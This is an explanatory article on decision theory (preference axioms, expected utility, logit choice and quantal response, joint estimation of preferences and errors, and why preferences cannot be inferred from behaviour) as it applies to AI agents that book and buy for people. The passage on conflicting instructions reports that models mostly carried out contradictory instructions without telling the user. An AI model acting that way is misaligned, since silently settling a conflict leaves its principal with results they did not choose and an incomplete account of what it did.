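# Bounded rationality and inconsistent preferences in AI agents that act on stated preferences

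## What makes a preference inconsistent, incomplete or imperfectly acted on?

An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone by taking actions such as searching, booking and buying. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Principals direct agents mostly in words that express preferences, meaning which outcomes the principal would rather have than others. Economists and philosophers spent much of the twentieth century defining what makes a set of preferences well ordered. Their definitions also provide terms for describing what goes wrong when an agent acts on a badly ordered set.

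In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) describe a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent buys it, and the itinerary includes an extremely long layover that the traveller would have wanted to avoid but never ruled out. The ticket may well be nonrefundable. Ellis and Huang attribute the problem to the traveller's difficulty in articulating preferences, and it can arise even if the agent has no preferences of its own.

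In their example, the stated preferences are incomplete because the instruction leaves something out. The same bad ticket could also result from inconsistent preferences, which contradict each other. The traveller might have written "cheapest fare, whatever the layover" in one message and "no layover over four hours" in the next. If the cheapest fare comes with a 26-hour layover, no ticket satisfies both. Or the traveller might have clearly asked for the cheapest flight with a layover under four hours, and the agent misread a departure time. That mistake is a case of bounded rationality, meaning decision-making limited by computation, information or attention, so that choices fall short of the best available.

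The remedies differ too. Searching more carefully can't tell an agent what the user wants on layovers if the instruction never mentioned them. In the shopping experiments of *Beyond expert users* (2026), every model scored highly when it received the user's preferences in full, and none matched that score when it had to learn them through conversation. The agents could search a catalogue well enough but were missing part of the instruction.

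There are several kinds of omission. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of agents in online shopping and travel booking, illustrates them with a user booking a flight to New York. The user forgets to mention dates, will compromise on layovers but not on price, starts with a budget below every available fare, and realises that checked luggage matters only when the agent shows a ticket that includes it. Asking about luggage at the start would have helped little, because the user had no preference about it yet. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model and the strongest of the five tested, satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time. Agents had the most trouble with preferences that were impossible to meet and those that formed during the conversation. Language models simulated the users, so the figure is a rough guide to how agents perform with people.

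An agent may act on contradictory preferences without telling the user, for example by booking a ticket for a traveller who sent two incompatible messages. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on instructions with conflicting requirements, such as an email of exactly five sentences that must also have at least ten. The better models of 2024 and 2025 could usually detect a conflict when asked whether there was one, but when told only to carry out the instruction, they mostly went ahead without mentioning it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alerted the user most often, in 45% of cases. When faced with one or two conflicts, GPT-4o satisfied some of the requirements without mentioning the rest 97.5% of the time.

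### Rankings, cycles and gaps

To say precisely what "incomplete" and "inconsistent" mean, decision theorists start from comparisons between pairs. Write A ≽ B for "the chooser holds A to be at least as good as B". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) derives the other notions from this preference relation. The chooser strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. The chooser is indifferent, written A ~ B, if both hold. Two requirements then do most of the work:

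- Completeness: for every pair of options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both).
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Someone who meets both requirements can rank any finite list of options from worst to best, with ties where needed, and number them so that preferred options get higher numbers. This numbering is called a utility function. At this stage only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 3 works as well as 1, 2, 300.

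Transitivity can fail even when each comparison looks sensible. Suppose the traveller chooses the shorter layover when fares differ by less than $150, and the cheaper flight when they differ by more. Flight A costs $900 with a 26-hour layover, flight B $1,000 with 12 hours, and flight C $1,100 with three. The traveller prefers C to B and B to A, because each step costs only $100 and saves many hours, but prefers A to C, because $200 is too much. An agent told to buy the best of the three cannot comply with this preference cycle, since the traveller prefers some other flight to each one. A cycle may also expose the traveller to a money pump, a sequence of trades, each acceptable, that leaves the traveller worse off than making none.

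A preference ranking is incomplete when it leaves some pair of options unranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of incompleteness. It is uniquely resolvable if the traveller has a definite limit on layovers that a moment's reflection would reveal, multiply resolvable if the traveller has never considered the question and could settle it either way, and irresolvable if the traveller cannot compare money saved with hours lost on one scale. Any of these could lie behind the instruction "buy the cheapest flight", so an incomplete instruction is weak evidence of how complete the traveller's own ranking is.

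An unranked pair of options is easy to confuse with a tie. Suppose the traveller compares the $900 flight with the 26-hour layover to a $1,400 flight with a two-hour layover and prefers neither. The airline then cuts the cheaper fare to $880, which the traveller prefers to paying $900 for the same seat. If the two flights had been exactly tied, the $20 saving should make the traveller prefer the cheaper one. If the traveller still prefers neither, the flights form a preferential gap, a pair that is neither ranked nor tied, so that slightly improving one option does not settle the choice.

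Philosophers call this test the small-improvement argument. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) trace it to a 1954 remark by the statistician Leonard Savage and work out what it assumes. Let x be the $900 ticket, x⁺ the $880 ticket and y the expensive one. The inference needs a form of transitivity, the rule that x⁺ ≻ x and x ~ y together imply x⁺ ≻ y. Raleigh therefore objects, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, that one can instead assume that the traveller's preferences are complete, in which case the same answers show that transitivity fails.

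The objection has some force. A person might rank everything but notice only differences above a certain size, much as nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee. A $20 difference is obvious between two identical tickets but could easily go unnoticed between two very different ones. The test shows that the traveller's preferences over the three tickets cannot be both complete and transitive. It leaves open which requirement to give up, but in either case an agent cannot tell from the $20 discount which ticket to buy.

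Another possibility is that people have complete preferences but report them with random error. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) replies that reported preferences shift systematically with how the options are presented, which random error would not produce. This is evidence against pure noise, but it does not show that preferences are incomplete, since a person could have a definite preference at every moment that changes with the wording.

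### Words and choices

A stated preference is one that a chooser expresses in words or as an answer to a question, without having to live with the result. An instruction to an agent with a credit card to book "the cheapest flight" fits this definition less well than a survey answer does, because the traveller will have to sit through any layover. Ellis and Huang still class such instructions as stated preferences, which is reasonable because the principal describes a choice and leaves the agent to make it.

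A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from choices that have real consequences for the chooser. If the traveller's last five bookings each cost $200 more than the cheapest fare and avoided a night in an airport, they conflict with the traveller's stated preference. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. Economists have largely declined to go that far. One objection is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, and the traveller may have bought the more expensive tickets without seeing the cheaper ones. Neither stated nor revealed preferences are reliable on their own, and Ellis and Huang ran an experiment to test which better guides an agent.

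*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) notes that preference in the psychological sense is naturally incomplete, while revealed preference is not. A traveller who has to be in Washington on Monday will book a flight even if she hasn't ranked the options. A method that counts the chosen flight as "at least as good as" the rejected one will record a ranking anyway, so booking histories alone tend to make people look more decided than they are.

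### The principal's preferences and the model's own

The preferences so far have all been the traveller's, but a language model can also report preferences as its own. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of outcomes, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and accepted only "A" or "B". The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. These questions involve no principal, unlike a question about which ticket a given traveller would want. They are like asking a travel agent about their own holidays rather than for a recommendation.

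Research on preferences in AI agents covers both the preferences users state and the agents' own leanings, and both can affect a single purchase. If a user's instructions for buying a ticket leave a choice open, the agent still has to pick one ticket, and its own leanings may decide which.

The same tools work for both because completeness and transitivity are properties of a pattern of comparisons, whatever produced it. Philosophers disagree about whether machines have preferences in any fuller sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some reserve preferences for beings with states of mind, while others ascribe them wherever doing so helps to explain behaviour. Even on the stricter view, a machine's behaviour may be interpretable as choice from a ranking, so a researcher can look for cycles in a model's answers without first settling whether the model has states of mind.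 But forcing the model to answer "A" or "B" creates the same problem as booking histories, because a model that picks each option half the time might be indifferent, have a preferential gap or be answering at random.

### Risk, and the limits of calculation

Flights involve chance as well as price, because connections fail and airlines cancel. Decision theorists represent an uncertain option as a lottery, a list of outcomes with a probability for each. They also require independence, which means that mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, should not change which one the agent prefers. If the traveller prefers the morning flight to the evening flight, they should also prefer a 90% chance of the morning flight with a 10% chance of cancellation to a 90% chance of the evening flight with the same 10% chance of cancellation. In symbols, for any lotteries p, q and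 r and any α above 0 and up to 1, if p ≻ q then αp + (1−α)r ≻ αq + (1−α)r.

A last axiom, continuity, rules out outcomes so good or so bad that any chance of them, however small, outweighs everything else. If the traveller prefers p to q and q to r, then she must prefer some mixture of p and r to q, and q to some other mixture of p and r.

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern connected these four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) to a formula. Anyone whose preferences satisfy them chooses as if maximising expected utility, the average utility of an option weighted by the probabilities of its outcomes. That is, there is a function u such that

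p ≽ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x).

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, gives a proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem that a computer has checked line by line. Once an agent knows the traveller's utility for each outcome, it can rank every gamble over those outcomes, including ones that nobody has asked the traveller about. The sizes of the differences between utilities matter as well as their order, and only the zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary. The theorem requires people only to choose as if they had calculated expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern were guarded about the premises. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* quotes them asking readers to accept "for the moment" an individual "whose system of preferences is all-embracing and complete".

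Independence is the axiom that people most famously break. The French economist Maurice Allais published the classic examples in 1953, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky later supplied a version with rounder numbers:

| Choice | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble | Common pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $3,000 for certain | 80% chance of $4,000 | Safer |
| Scaled down | 25% chance of $3,000 | 20% chance of $4,000 | Riskier |

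The scaled-down gambles cut every chance of winning in the original ones to a quarter, and the resulting pattern is called the common-ratio effect. If winning nothing has zero utility, choosing a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000 means that u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000). Choosing a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000 means that 0.2 u(4,000) > 0.25 u(3,000). Dividing both sides by 0.25 gives 0.8 u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first inequality, so no utility function fits both choices. Each scaled-down gamble is its original mixed with a 75% chance of nothing, and under the independence axiom, adding the same component to both gambles should not change which one a person prefers. An agent that fitted a utility function to the original choice would therefore pick the wrong gamble in the scaled-down one.

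How often people show the common-ratio effect depends heavily on the experiment. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, reanalysed 143 experimental designs from 39 articles. The effect appeared in 59.4% of the designs, was absent in 30.1%, and was reversed in 10.5%. The effect was more likely when the prizes were high and hypothetical.

Some of this inconsistency may be error. The scaled-down gambles differ in expected utility by only a quarter as much as the originals, so a person who sometimes chooses by mistake will do so more often with them, and reversals will appear even if the underlying preferences respect independence. McGranaghan and colleagues made this argument in 2024. They had people put values on gambles instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the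 Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, answer that the valuation method is biased, and argue for a stricter test based on choices. They disagree about whether the data show preferences that violate the independence axiom or imperfect choices by people whose preferences satisfy it.

A choice can be imperfect without being careless. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon argued that there was no evidence that people perform the calculations classical theory demands in decisions of any complexity, and he proposed a procedure they could manage. The chooser sets an aspiration level, which is the minimum result they would find satisfactory, examines options as they turn up, and takes the first that meets it. Someone selling a house might settle on $15,000 and accept the first offer that reaches it, without estimating what later buyers would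 pay. The aspiration level rises if good offers come easily and falls if none come. Simon later named this satisficing, and the phrase "bounded rationality" followed in a 1957 book, according to Competition Policy International. An agent buying a flight satisfices if it takes the first fare it finds under $1,200 with a layover under five hours. It may miss a better ticket. Whether that counts as a fault depends on how much time and effort further searching would have taken, which Simon argued a chooser with limited knowledge usually cannot work out either.

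## How can an agent that chooses imperfectly be modelled?

A utility function picks out one best ticket for the traveller and predicts the same purchase every time. People and language models choose less consistently. The standard remedy is to keep the utility function and add a description of the errors, so that the combined model gives each option a probability. An analyst can then use the model to estimate preferences from choices that contain mistakes, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the errors are described.

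### Random utility and the logit choice rule

Random utility theory splits the value of an option into a systematic part, which reflects the chooser's preferences, and an error term. The error might stand for a misread departure time, a passing mood or something the chooser cares about but the analyst cannot see. The chooser takes the option with the highest total at the moment of choice. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) applies this framework to language-model agents that buy things for users.

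The choice probabilities depend on the distribution of the errors. The most common assumption is that each option gets an independent error from the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Suppose that options A and B have utilities u(A) and u(B), that their errors are z(A) and z(B), and that a number β scales the errors down. The chooser takes A if

u(A) + z(A)/β > u(B) + z(B)/β.

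Writing d for the difference u(A) − u(B), this is the same as z(B) < z(A) + βd. If z(A) has the value x, the condition holds with probability exp(−exp(−x − βd)). Averaging over all values of x, and substituting t = exp(−x), gives

P(A) = ∫ exp(−t[1 + exp(−βd)]) dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)),

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. Multiplying top and bottom by exp(βu(A)) puts the result in its usual form, which extends to any number of options by adding terms to the denominator:

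P(A) = exp(βu(A)) / [exp(βu(A)) + exp(βu(B))].

This is the logit choice rule, also known as the Boltzmann or softmax rule, and β is the precision. With utilities of 2 and 1, it gives these results:

| Precision | Chance of choosing the better option | Average utility lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |

Errors become more common as options get closer in value. At a precision of 5, an agent choosing between utilities of 2 and 1.9 takes the better option only 62% of the time. This pattern is the basis for the suggestion that error explains some of the common-ratio effect. Someone who picks the better of the original Allais gambles 88% of the time would pick the better scaled-down gamble only 62% of the time, because the difference in expected utility is a quarter as large. But if everyone had the same preferences, most people would still choose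 the better gamble in each pair, so errors of this kind could not make the majority switch.

When an agent chooses between two options, the logit rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to rank items from paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) defines an item's utility as the logarithm of its strength, which turns one formula into the other. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that developers have used the model to fine-tune language models, including ChatGPT, on human comparisons of their answers. Replacing Gumbel errors with Gaussian ones gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model. According to *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes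 shrinkage* (2018), the two models differ very little in practice.

The assumption that the errors are independent matters more. Under the logit rule, the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever else is on offer, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) traces it to the choice axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Suppose the traveller has no preference between a morning and an evening flight and picks each half the time. A search site then lists the same morning flight twice, under two airline codes. The rule now gives each of the three listings a third of the choices, so the chance of a morning departure rises to two thirds. A duplicate listing would hardly sway a real traveller. The rule goes wrong because it draws separate errors for the two morning listings, even though anything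 that makes one attractive also makes the other attractive. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a statistical review, singles out independence of irrelevant alternatives as a particular concern.

Choices alone do not determine the scale of the utilities. The logit rule uses only differences in utility, so adding 100 to every utility leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The rule also multiplies those differences by the precision, so utilities of 2 and 1 with a precision of 5 give the same probabilities as utilities of 10 and 5 with a precision of 1. Analysts therefore cannot distinguish a careful chooser with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences using any amount of choice data. They fix the scale by convention, such as by measuring utility in dollars. Comparing the precision of two agents makes sense only if their utilities are in the same units.

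Before producing each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Standard sampling then picks a token with probability proportional to exp(logit/temperature), where temperature controls how random the output is. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is exactly the logit choice rule, with the logits as utilities and the inverse of the temperature as the precision. When a model must answer with a single letter and its weights are public, a researcher can read the scores directly instead of estimating them from repeated choices.

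The match is exact only for a fixed prompt, because adding an option changes the prompt, which may change every score. Buchanan and Foster offered twelve models menus of investments that differed in expected return and risk, and found that adding a third investment that was plainly worse could shift the strength of preference between the first two. The models therefore violated independence of irrelevant alternatives, even though the sampling formula satisfies it. The temperature setting also doesn't give the precision of a model that reasons at length before answering, because sampling then affects every step of the reasoning as well as the final letter.

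### A cost for departing from the default

The logit rule can also be derived without random errors. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start from an agent with a default policy, the probabilities p₀ with which it would choose without evaluating the options. Evaluating them lets the agent move to better probabilities p, but this uses resources such as time or energy.

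They make three assumptions about this cost. Narrowing the possibilities to some event has a cost that depends only on the event's probability; the costs of successive steps add up; and less probable events cost more to reach. The only formula that meets all three is −(1/β) log p, where β sets the exchange rate between information and utility. Narrowing eight equally likely tickets to one, for example, costs three times as much as narrowing two to one, because it takes three halvings. The agent then chooses p to maximise

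Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log[p(x)/p₀(x)].

The first term is expected utility. The sum in the second is the relative entropy, a measure of how far p has moved from the default, which is zero if the agent keeps to the default and positive otherwise. The solution is

p(x) = p₀(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(x) exp(βU(x)).

To see why, call this solution p\*. Written in terms of p\*, the objective equals (1/β) log Z minus 1/β times the relative entropy of p from p\*. The first term does not depend on p, and the relative entropy is smallest when p equals p\*, so p\* maximizes the objective. The agent therefore reweights its default probabilities by exponentiated utility. If the default gives every option the same probability, p₀ cancels and the logit rule remains.

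An uneven default changes the results a lot. Suppose a shopping agent is choosing between two tickets and, without evaluating them, would pick the first one on the page 90% of the time. The first ticket has a utility of 1 and the second a utility of 2. The agent picks the better ticket 10% of the time at a precision of 0, 23% at a precision of 1 and 94% at a precision of 5. With an even default, the figures are 50%, 73% and 99%.

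The formula also puts an upper bound on the expected utility lost through imperfect choice. With an even default over n options, the expected utility is at most (log n)/β below the best option's utility, because Z is at least exp(β × the highest utility)/n. For two options and a precision of 5, the bound is 0.14, while the actual loss in the example is 0.007. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) uses a bound on the same gap in a model of a user advised by several AI systems. At reasonable levels of precision, a user who follows the logit rule does nearly as well on average as one who always takes the best action.

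In the limit of infinite β, the agent always takes the best option, and when β is zero, it follows its default. Ortega and Braun also allow β to be negative. An agent with a very large negative β is "anti-rational" and reliably picks the worst option.

This derivation gives a reason for the logit rule but does not explain how a real agent would carry it out. The penalty depends on how far the probabilities move, not on the number of calculations, whereas Herbert Simon's house seller saved effort by not looking at later offers. With an even default, the two derivations also predict identical choices, so an analyst cannot tell from a fitted precision of 5 whether the agent was noisy or saving effort. The agent may also have been forced to pick between options it does not rank, which can look like noise too.

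### Imperfect players in games

In a game, the value of each action depends on what the other players do, so one player's errors change what is best for the others. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey extended the logit rule to games in 1995 with quantal response equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each player applies the logit rule to expected payoffs calculated from the other players' actual choice probabilities, including their errors. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) explains that as precision grows, quantal response equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

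A game called asymmetric matching pennies shows how the two kinds of equilibrium differ. Each cell gives the prize for the Row player and then the prize for the Column player:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In a Nash equilibrium, each player must mix actions so that the opponent gains nothing by favouring one action over another. Column is indifferent only if Row plays Top half the time, whatever the value of k, while Row is indifferent only if Column plays Left with probability 1/k. Raising k, Row's prize for Top, from 2 to 8 should therefore leave Row's behaviour unchanged and cut Column's use of Left from 50% to 12.5%.

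In a quantal response equilibrium, Row responds to the bigger prize. If Column plays Left with probability q, Top beats Bottom by kq − 1 on average, and Row's chance of playing Top rises with that difference. If Row plays Top with probability p, Left beats Right by 1 − 2p. Solving the two logit equations together for k = 8 and a precision of 1 shows Row playing Top 84% of the time and Column playing Left 34% of the time. Top keeps its advantage because Column plays Left by mistake so often.

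Human players do favour the bigger prize. In a 2001 experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, 96% of Row players chose Top in the game corresponding to k = 8. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave the game to six language models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with hypothetical dollar prizes. At k = 8, the models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies when they reasoned before answering. Quantal response equilibrium also predicts that Row players will favour Top, but if both players have the same precision, it predicts Top at most about 85% of the time, whatever that precision is. A precise Row player facing a much less precise Column player could reach 96%.

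The replies also show that most of the apparent randomness was systematic. Foster varied the actions' letter labels and their order in the prompt, and gave each version to the models many times. At k = 2, where the game is symmetric, Google's Gemma 4 played Row by choosing the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. It chose Top half the time overall because the experiment listed each action first equally often. An analyst who saw only the pooled replies could have mistaken this order effect for random choices between equally good actions.

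A default policy describes this pattern better than random error does. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) separates an option's utility from a bias attached to that option, and shows that as noise disappears, utility decides the choice and bias only breaks ties. The reasoning models behaved roughly this way, since listing order mattered mainly where the payoffs left them indifferent. But Nvidia's Nemotron chose the first-listed action in 95.5% of its replies as Column, including in games with asymmetric payoffs.

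The models were also poor at deliberately choosing at random. Foster asked them to choose between two letters with given probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 always chose the more likely letter if they reasoned first. Access to a random-number generator nearly eliminated the errors in this task for all six models. In the game, some models did not use the generator, and an opponent who had studied the models' past choices could still have earned about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six.

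A fitted precision depends on the payoffs the analyst assumes. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) fits the logit form of quantal response to language models playing several games. For one of these, a bluffing game, the payoff formula used in the fit included a bonus for bluffing that the game did not award. The paper therefore treats the fitted precision as a measure of how sharply choices respond to that formula, and does not compare it with human estimates. A low precision may mean that a model chooses carelessly or that it is pursuing something the analyst left out.

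### The Preference-Behavior Model

One way to deal with that ambiguity is to estimate preferences and several kinds of imperfection together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) does this with the Preference-Behavior Model, which has a utility function for what an agent values and five further parameters for how those values turn into actions.

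The utility function covers four features of an outcome: the agent's own payoff X, a partner's payoff Y, the gap between the two, and an environmental effect E. It is

U = (1/10) × { m[(1 − a)X + aY] − g|X − Y| + eE }.

Here m is the weight on money, and a is altruism, the share of that weight that goes to the partner's payoff. At a = 0 the agent counts only its own payoff, and at a = 0.5 it counts both equally. The weight g is positive for an agent that dislikes inequality and negative for one that seeks it, and e is the weight on the environment. Neither m nor e can be negative. The absolute values of m, g and e must sum to one, which fixes the scale of utility so that precision has a definite meaning. Payoffs are divided by 10 to express them in multiples of the ten tokens that players receive each round.

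Take an agent with m = 0.6, a = 0.25, g = 0.2 and e = 0.2. Keeping most of its tokens would give it 12, its partner 4 and the environment 5, for a utility of 0.54. Sharing would give each player 8 and the environment 10, for a utility of 0.68. An agent that chose perfectly would always share. The five behavioural parameters allow for departures from that:

- **Precision (β)** sets how reliably the agent picks higher-valued actions, as in the logit rule.
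- **Discounting (δ)** sets how much weight future rounds get, from none at 0 to full weight at 1.
- **One-step planning (ω)** is the probability that the agent looks only at the current round when making a decision.
- **Repetition (b)** makes the agent more likely to repeat its last action if positive, and less likely if negative.
- **Lapses (ε)** are the share of decisions in which the agent picks an action uniformly at random.

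Discounting and one-step planning differ in that the first shrinks the future a little on every decision, while the second ignores it entirely on some decisions. The model works out the value of each action twice, once looking ahead to the last round and once looking only at the current one. It turns each set of values into probabilities with the logit rule, adding b to the exponent of the action taken last time. It then combines the two:

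P(action) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(action, full planning) + ω × P(action, one-step planning)] + ε/n,

where n is the number of available actions.

Suppose the agent in the example is in the last round, so that the two kinds of planning agree, and that it can only keep or share. With a precision of 20, the difference of 0.14 in utility gives sharing a probability of 94%. If the agent kept its tokens last time and b is 1, the probability falls to 86%. Adding a lapse rate of 10% lowers it further to 82%.

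Estimation works backwards from the agent's actions to its preference weights and behavioural parameters. For any candidate set of these values, the model gives a probability to each action the agent took, and multiplying these probabilities shows how well the candidate explains the data. Abels and colleagues combine this with prior probabilities, which treat all mixes of the preference weights as equally plausible but favour precise, far-sighted behaviour unless the data suggest otherwise. A sampling algorithm, Markov chain Monte Carlo, then draws parameter sets in proportion to their combined probability. Estimating the weights and behavioural parameters together matters because different causes can produce the same action. A small contribution to a shared fund might come from indifference to the partner, short-sighted planning or discounting, and the estimates of the preference weights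 reflect that uncertainty.

They applied the method to three open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B from Meta and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played three games of one to five rounds with a scripted partner, choosing a number from 0 to 10 in each round:

- In the public goods game, a contributed token returned less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the pair in total.
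- In the collective-risk dilemma, the players risked losing part of what they had kept if their joint contributions fell short of a threshold.
- In the common-pool resource dilemma, they drew on a shared stock that could collapse.

The prompt stated the partner's rule, so mistaken beliefs about the partner were less likely to distort the estimates. Each game had 500 scenarios, with payoffs varied so that self-interest, altruism, equality and the environment favoured different actions.

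The same models also completed fifteen elicitation instruments, ten established in behavioural economics and five designed for the experiment. In a typical task, the model divided tokens between itself and either a passive recipient or an environmental charity. Each task was a single decision, so the only parameters needed alongside the preference weights were precision and lapses. Twenty-four persona profiles specified what the models should care about, for example only their own payoff, or equality and the environment together. A control condition gave no such instruction.

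Without a persona, all three models weighted their own and the recipient's payoffs about equally in the elicitation tasks, but their estimated altruism was close to zero in every game. Their weight on the environment was also high in the elicitation tasks and much lower in the games, and it was close to zero for all three models in the common-pool game.

Poor planning cannot fully account for the difference. Abels and colleagues used the parameters fitted to the elicitation answers to predict choices in the final round of each game, where there is no future to plan for. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted. It is less clear which set of estimates better reflects what the models value, because the tokens were worth nothing to them in either setting and the tasks differed in length and wording as well as in strategy.

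When the models were given personas, the estimated weights broadly followed the instructions. Correlations between the intended and estimated weights were 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the elicitation tasks. These figures pool all four preference dimensions and include many extreme profiles, which are the easiest to tell apart. The models were worse at distinguishing instructions that differed by less. In the games, the estimated weight on money averaged 0.47 for profiles meant to give it a third of the weight and 0.48 for those meant to give it half. A persona told to care only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but 0.42 in the common-pool game, so a user who gave an agent that instruction could not rely on it to have the same priorities in both settings.

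Abels and colleagues then used the fitted model to predict choices in scenarios left out of the estimation, and it generally did better than four simpler alternatives. One alternative fixed the preferences at the values the personas called for and fitted only the behavioural parameters. Its predictions were significantly worse on all six measures in every game, so the agents were departing from their instructions in ways that recurred across scenarios, which random error would not explain. Another alternative fitted the preferences but assumed near-perfect choice and planning, and its predictions were also worse. Allowing for mistakes therefore improved the predictions, though this does not prove that it brought the estimated preferences closer to the truth.

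The fitted parameters also carried over from one game to another. For most combinations, a model fitted in one game predicted the most likely action in another at least as accurately as a perfect planner given the persona's intended preferences. The exceptions were Qwen in the common-pool game and Muse when parameters from the common-pool game were used to predict the public goods game. Parameters fitted in the collective-risk dilemma predicted the other two games best, on every measure and for every model. The dilemma's similarity to both games may help, since a player who contributes gives something up immediately and can also avert a shared loss.

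This comparison somewhat favours the preference estimates, because the behavioural parameters carried over along with the preferences, while the perfect planner had no allowance for error. Part of the advantage may therefore come from knowing how a model makes mistakes. Comparing the preference weights directly gives separate evidence. Estimates from one game generally correlated with those from another about as well as the persona's intended weights did, or better. Elicited weights did worse, especially for money and the environment. Watching one of these models play one game should therefore predict its actions in another better than asking it a battery of questions, at least when the partner's rule is known and the games are short.

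### When opposite preferences fit the same choices

Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. Armstrong and Mindermann had already proved a much stronger version of this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward function, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer wants to recover the reward function but sees only the behaviour.

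Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line: for whatever reward you like, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. Three planners are enough to show the problem. Suppose the traveller almost always buys the ticket with the short layover rather than the cheap one. Ortega and Braun's formula reproduces that behaviour in three ways:

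| Traveller | Precision | Utility of short layover | Utility of cheap ticket | Default | Buys short layover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 5 | 2 | 1 | Even | 99.3% |
| Anti-rational | −5 | 1 | 2 | Even | 99.3% |
| Indifferent, with a fixed habit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.3% short layover | 99.3% |

An agent that wants to help should buy the short layover for the rational traveller and the cheap ticket for the anti-rational one. The choice makes no difference to the indifferent traveller. Watching more purchases will not show which account is right, because all three predict the same purchases. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

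This is worse than the problem of scale, because doubling every utility leaves the best ticket unchanged, whereas reversing the utilities makes it the worst. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy the helping agent follows, some reward function consistent with the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible. With two tickets, an agent that picks either one may be making the worst choice, and tossing a coin only reduces its expected loss to half the worst possible.

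Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this principle gives little reason to reject the theory that the traveller is anti-rational and has reversed preferences. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the planner and the reward. Reversing both takes only a few extra lines of code, so the true account and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

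Accounts that nobody would accept can be simpler still. Any planner and reward that fit the traveller's behaviour must between them contain enough information to reproduce it, so no account can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three accounts come close to that minimum:

- The traveller has no preferences and just produces this behaviour.
- The traveller gets a reward of one for whatever they in fact do and zero for anything else, and maximises that reward.
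- The traveller gets a penalty of one for whatever they in fact do, and tries to do as badly as possible.

A realistic model would also have to include, for example, how far an irrelevant number shifts the price a person will pay and why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

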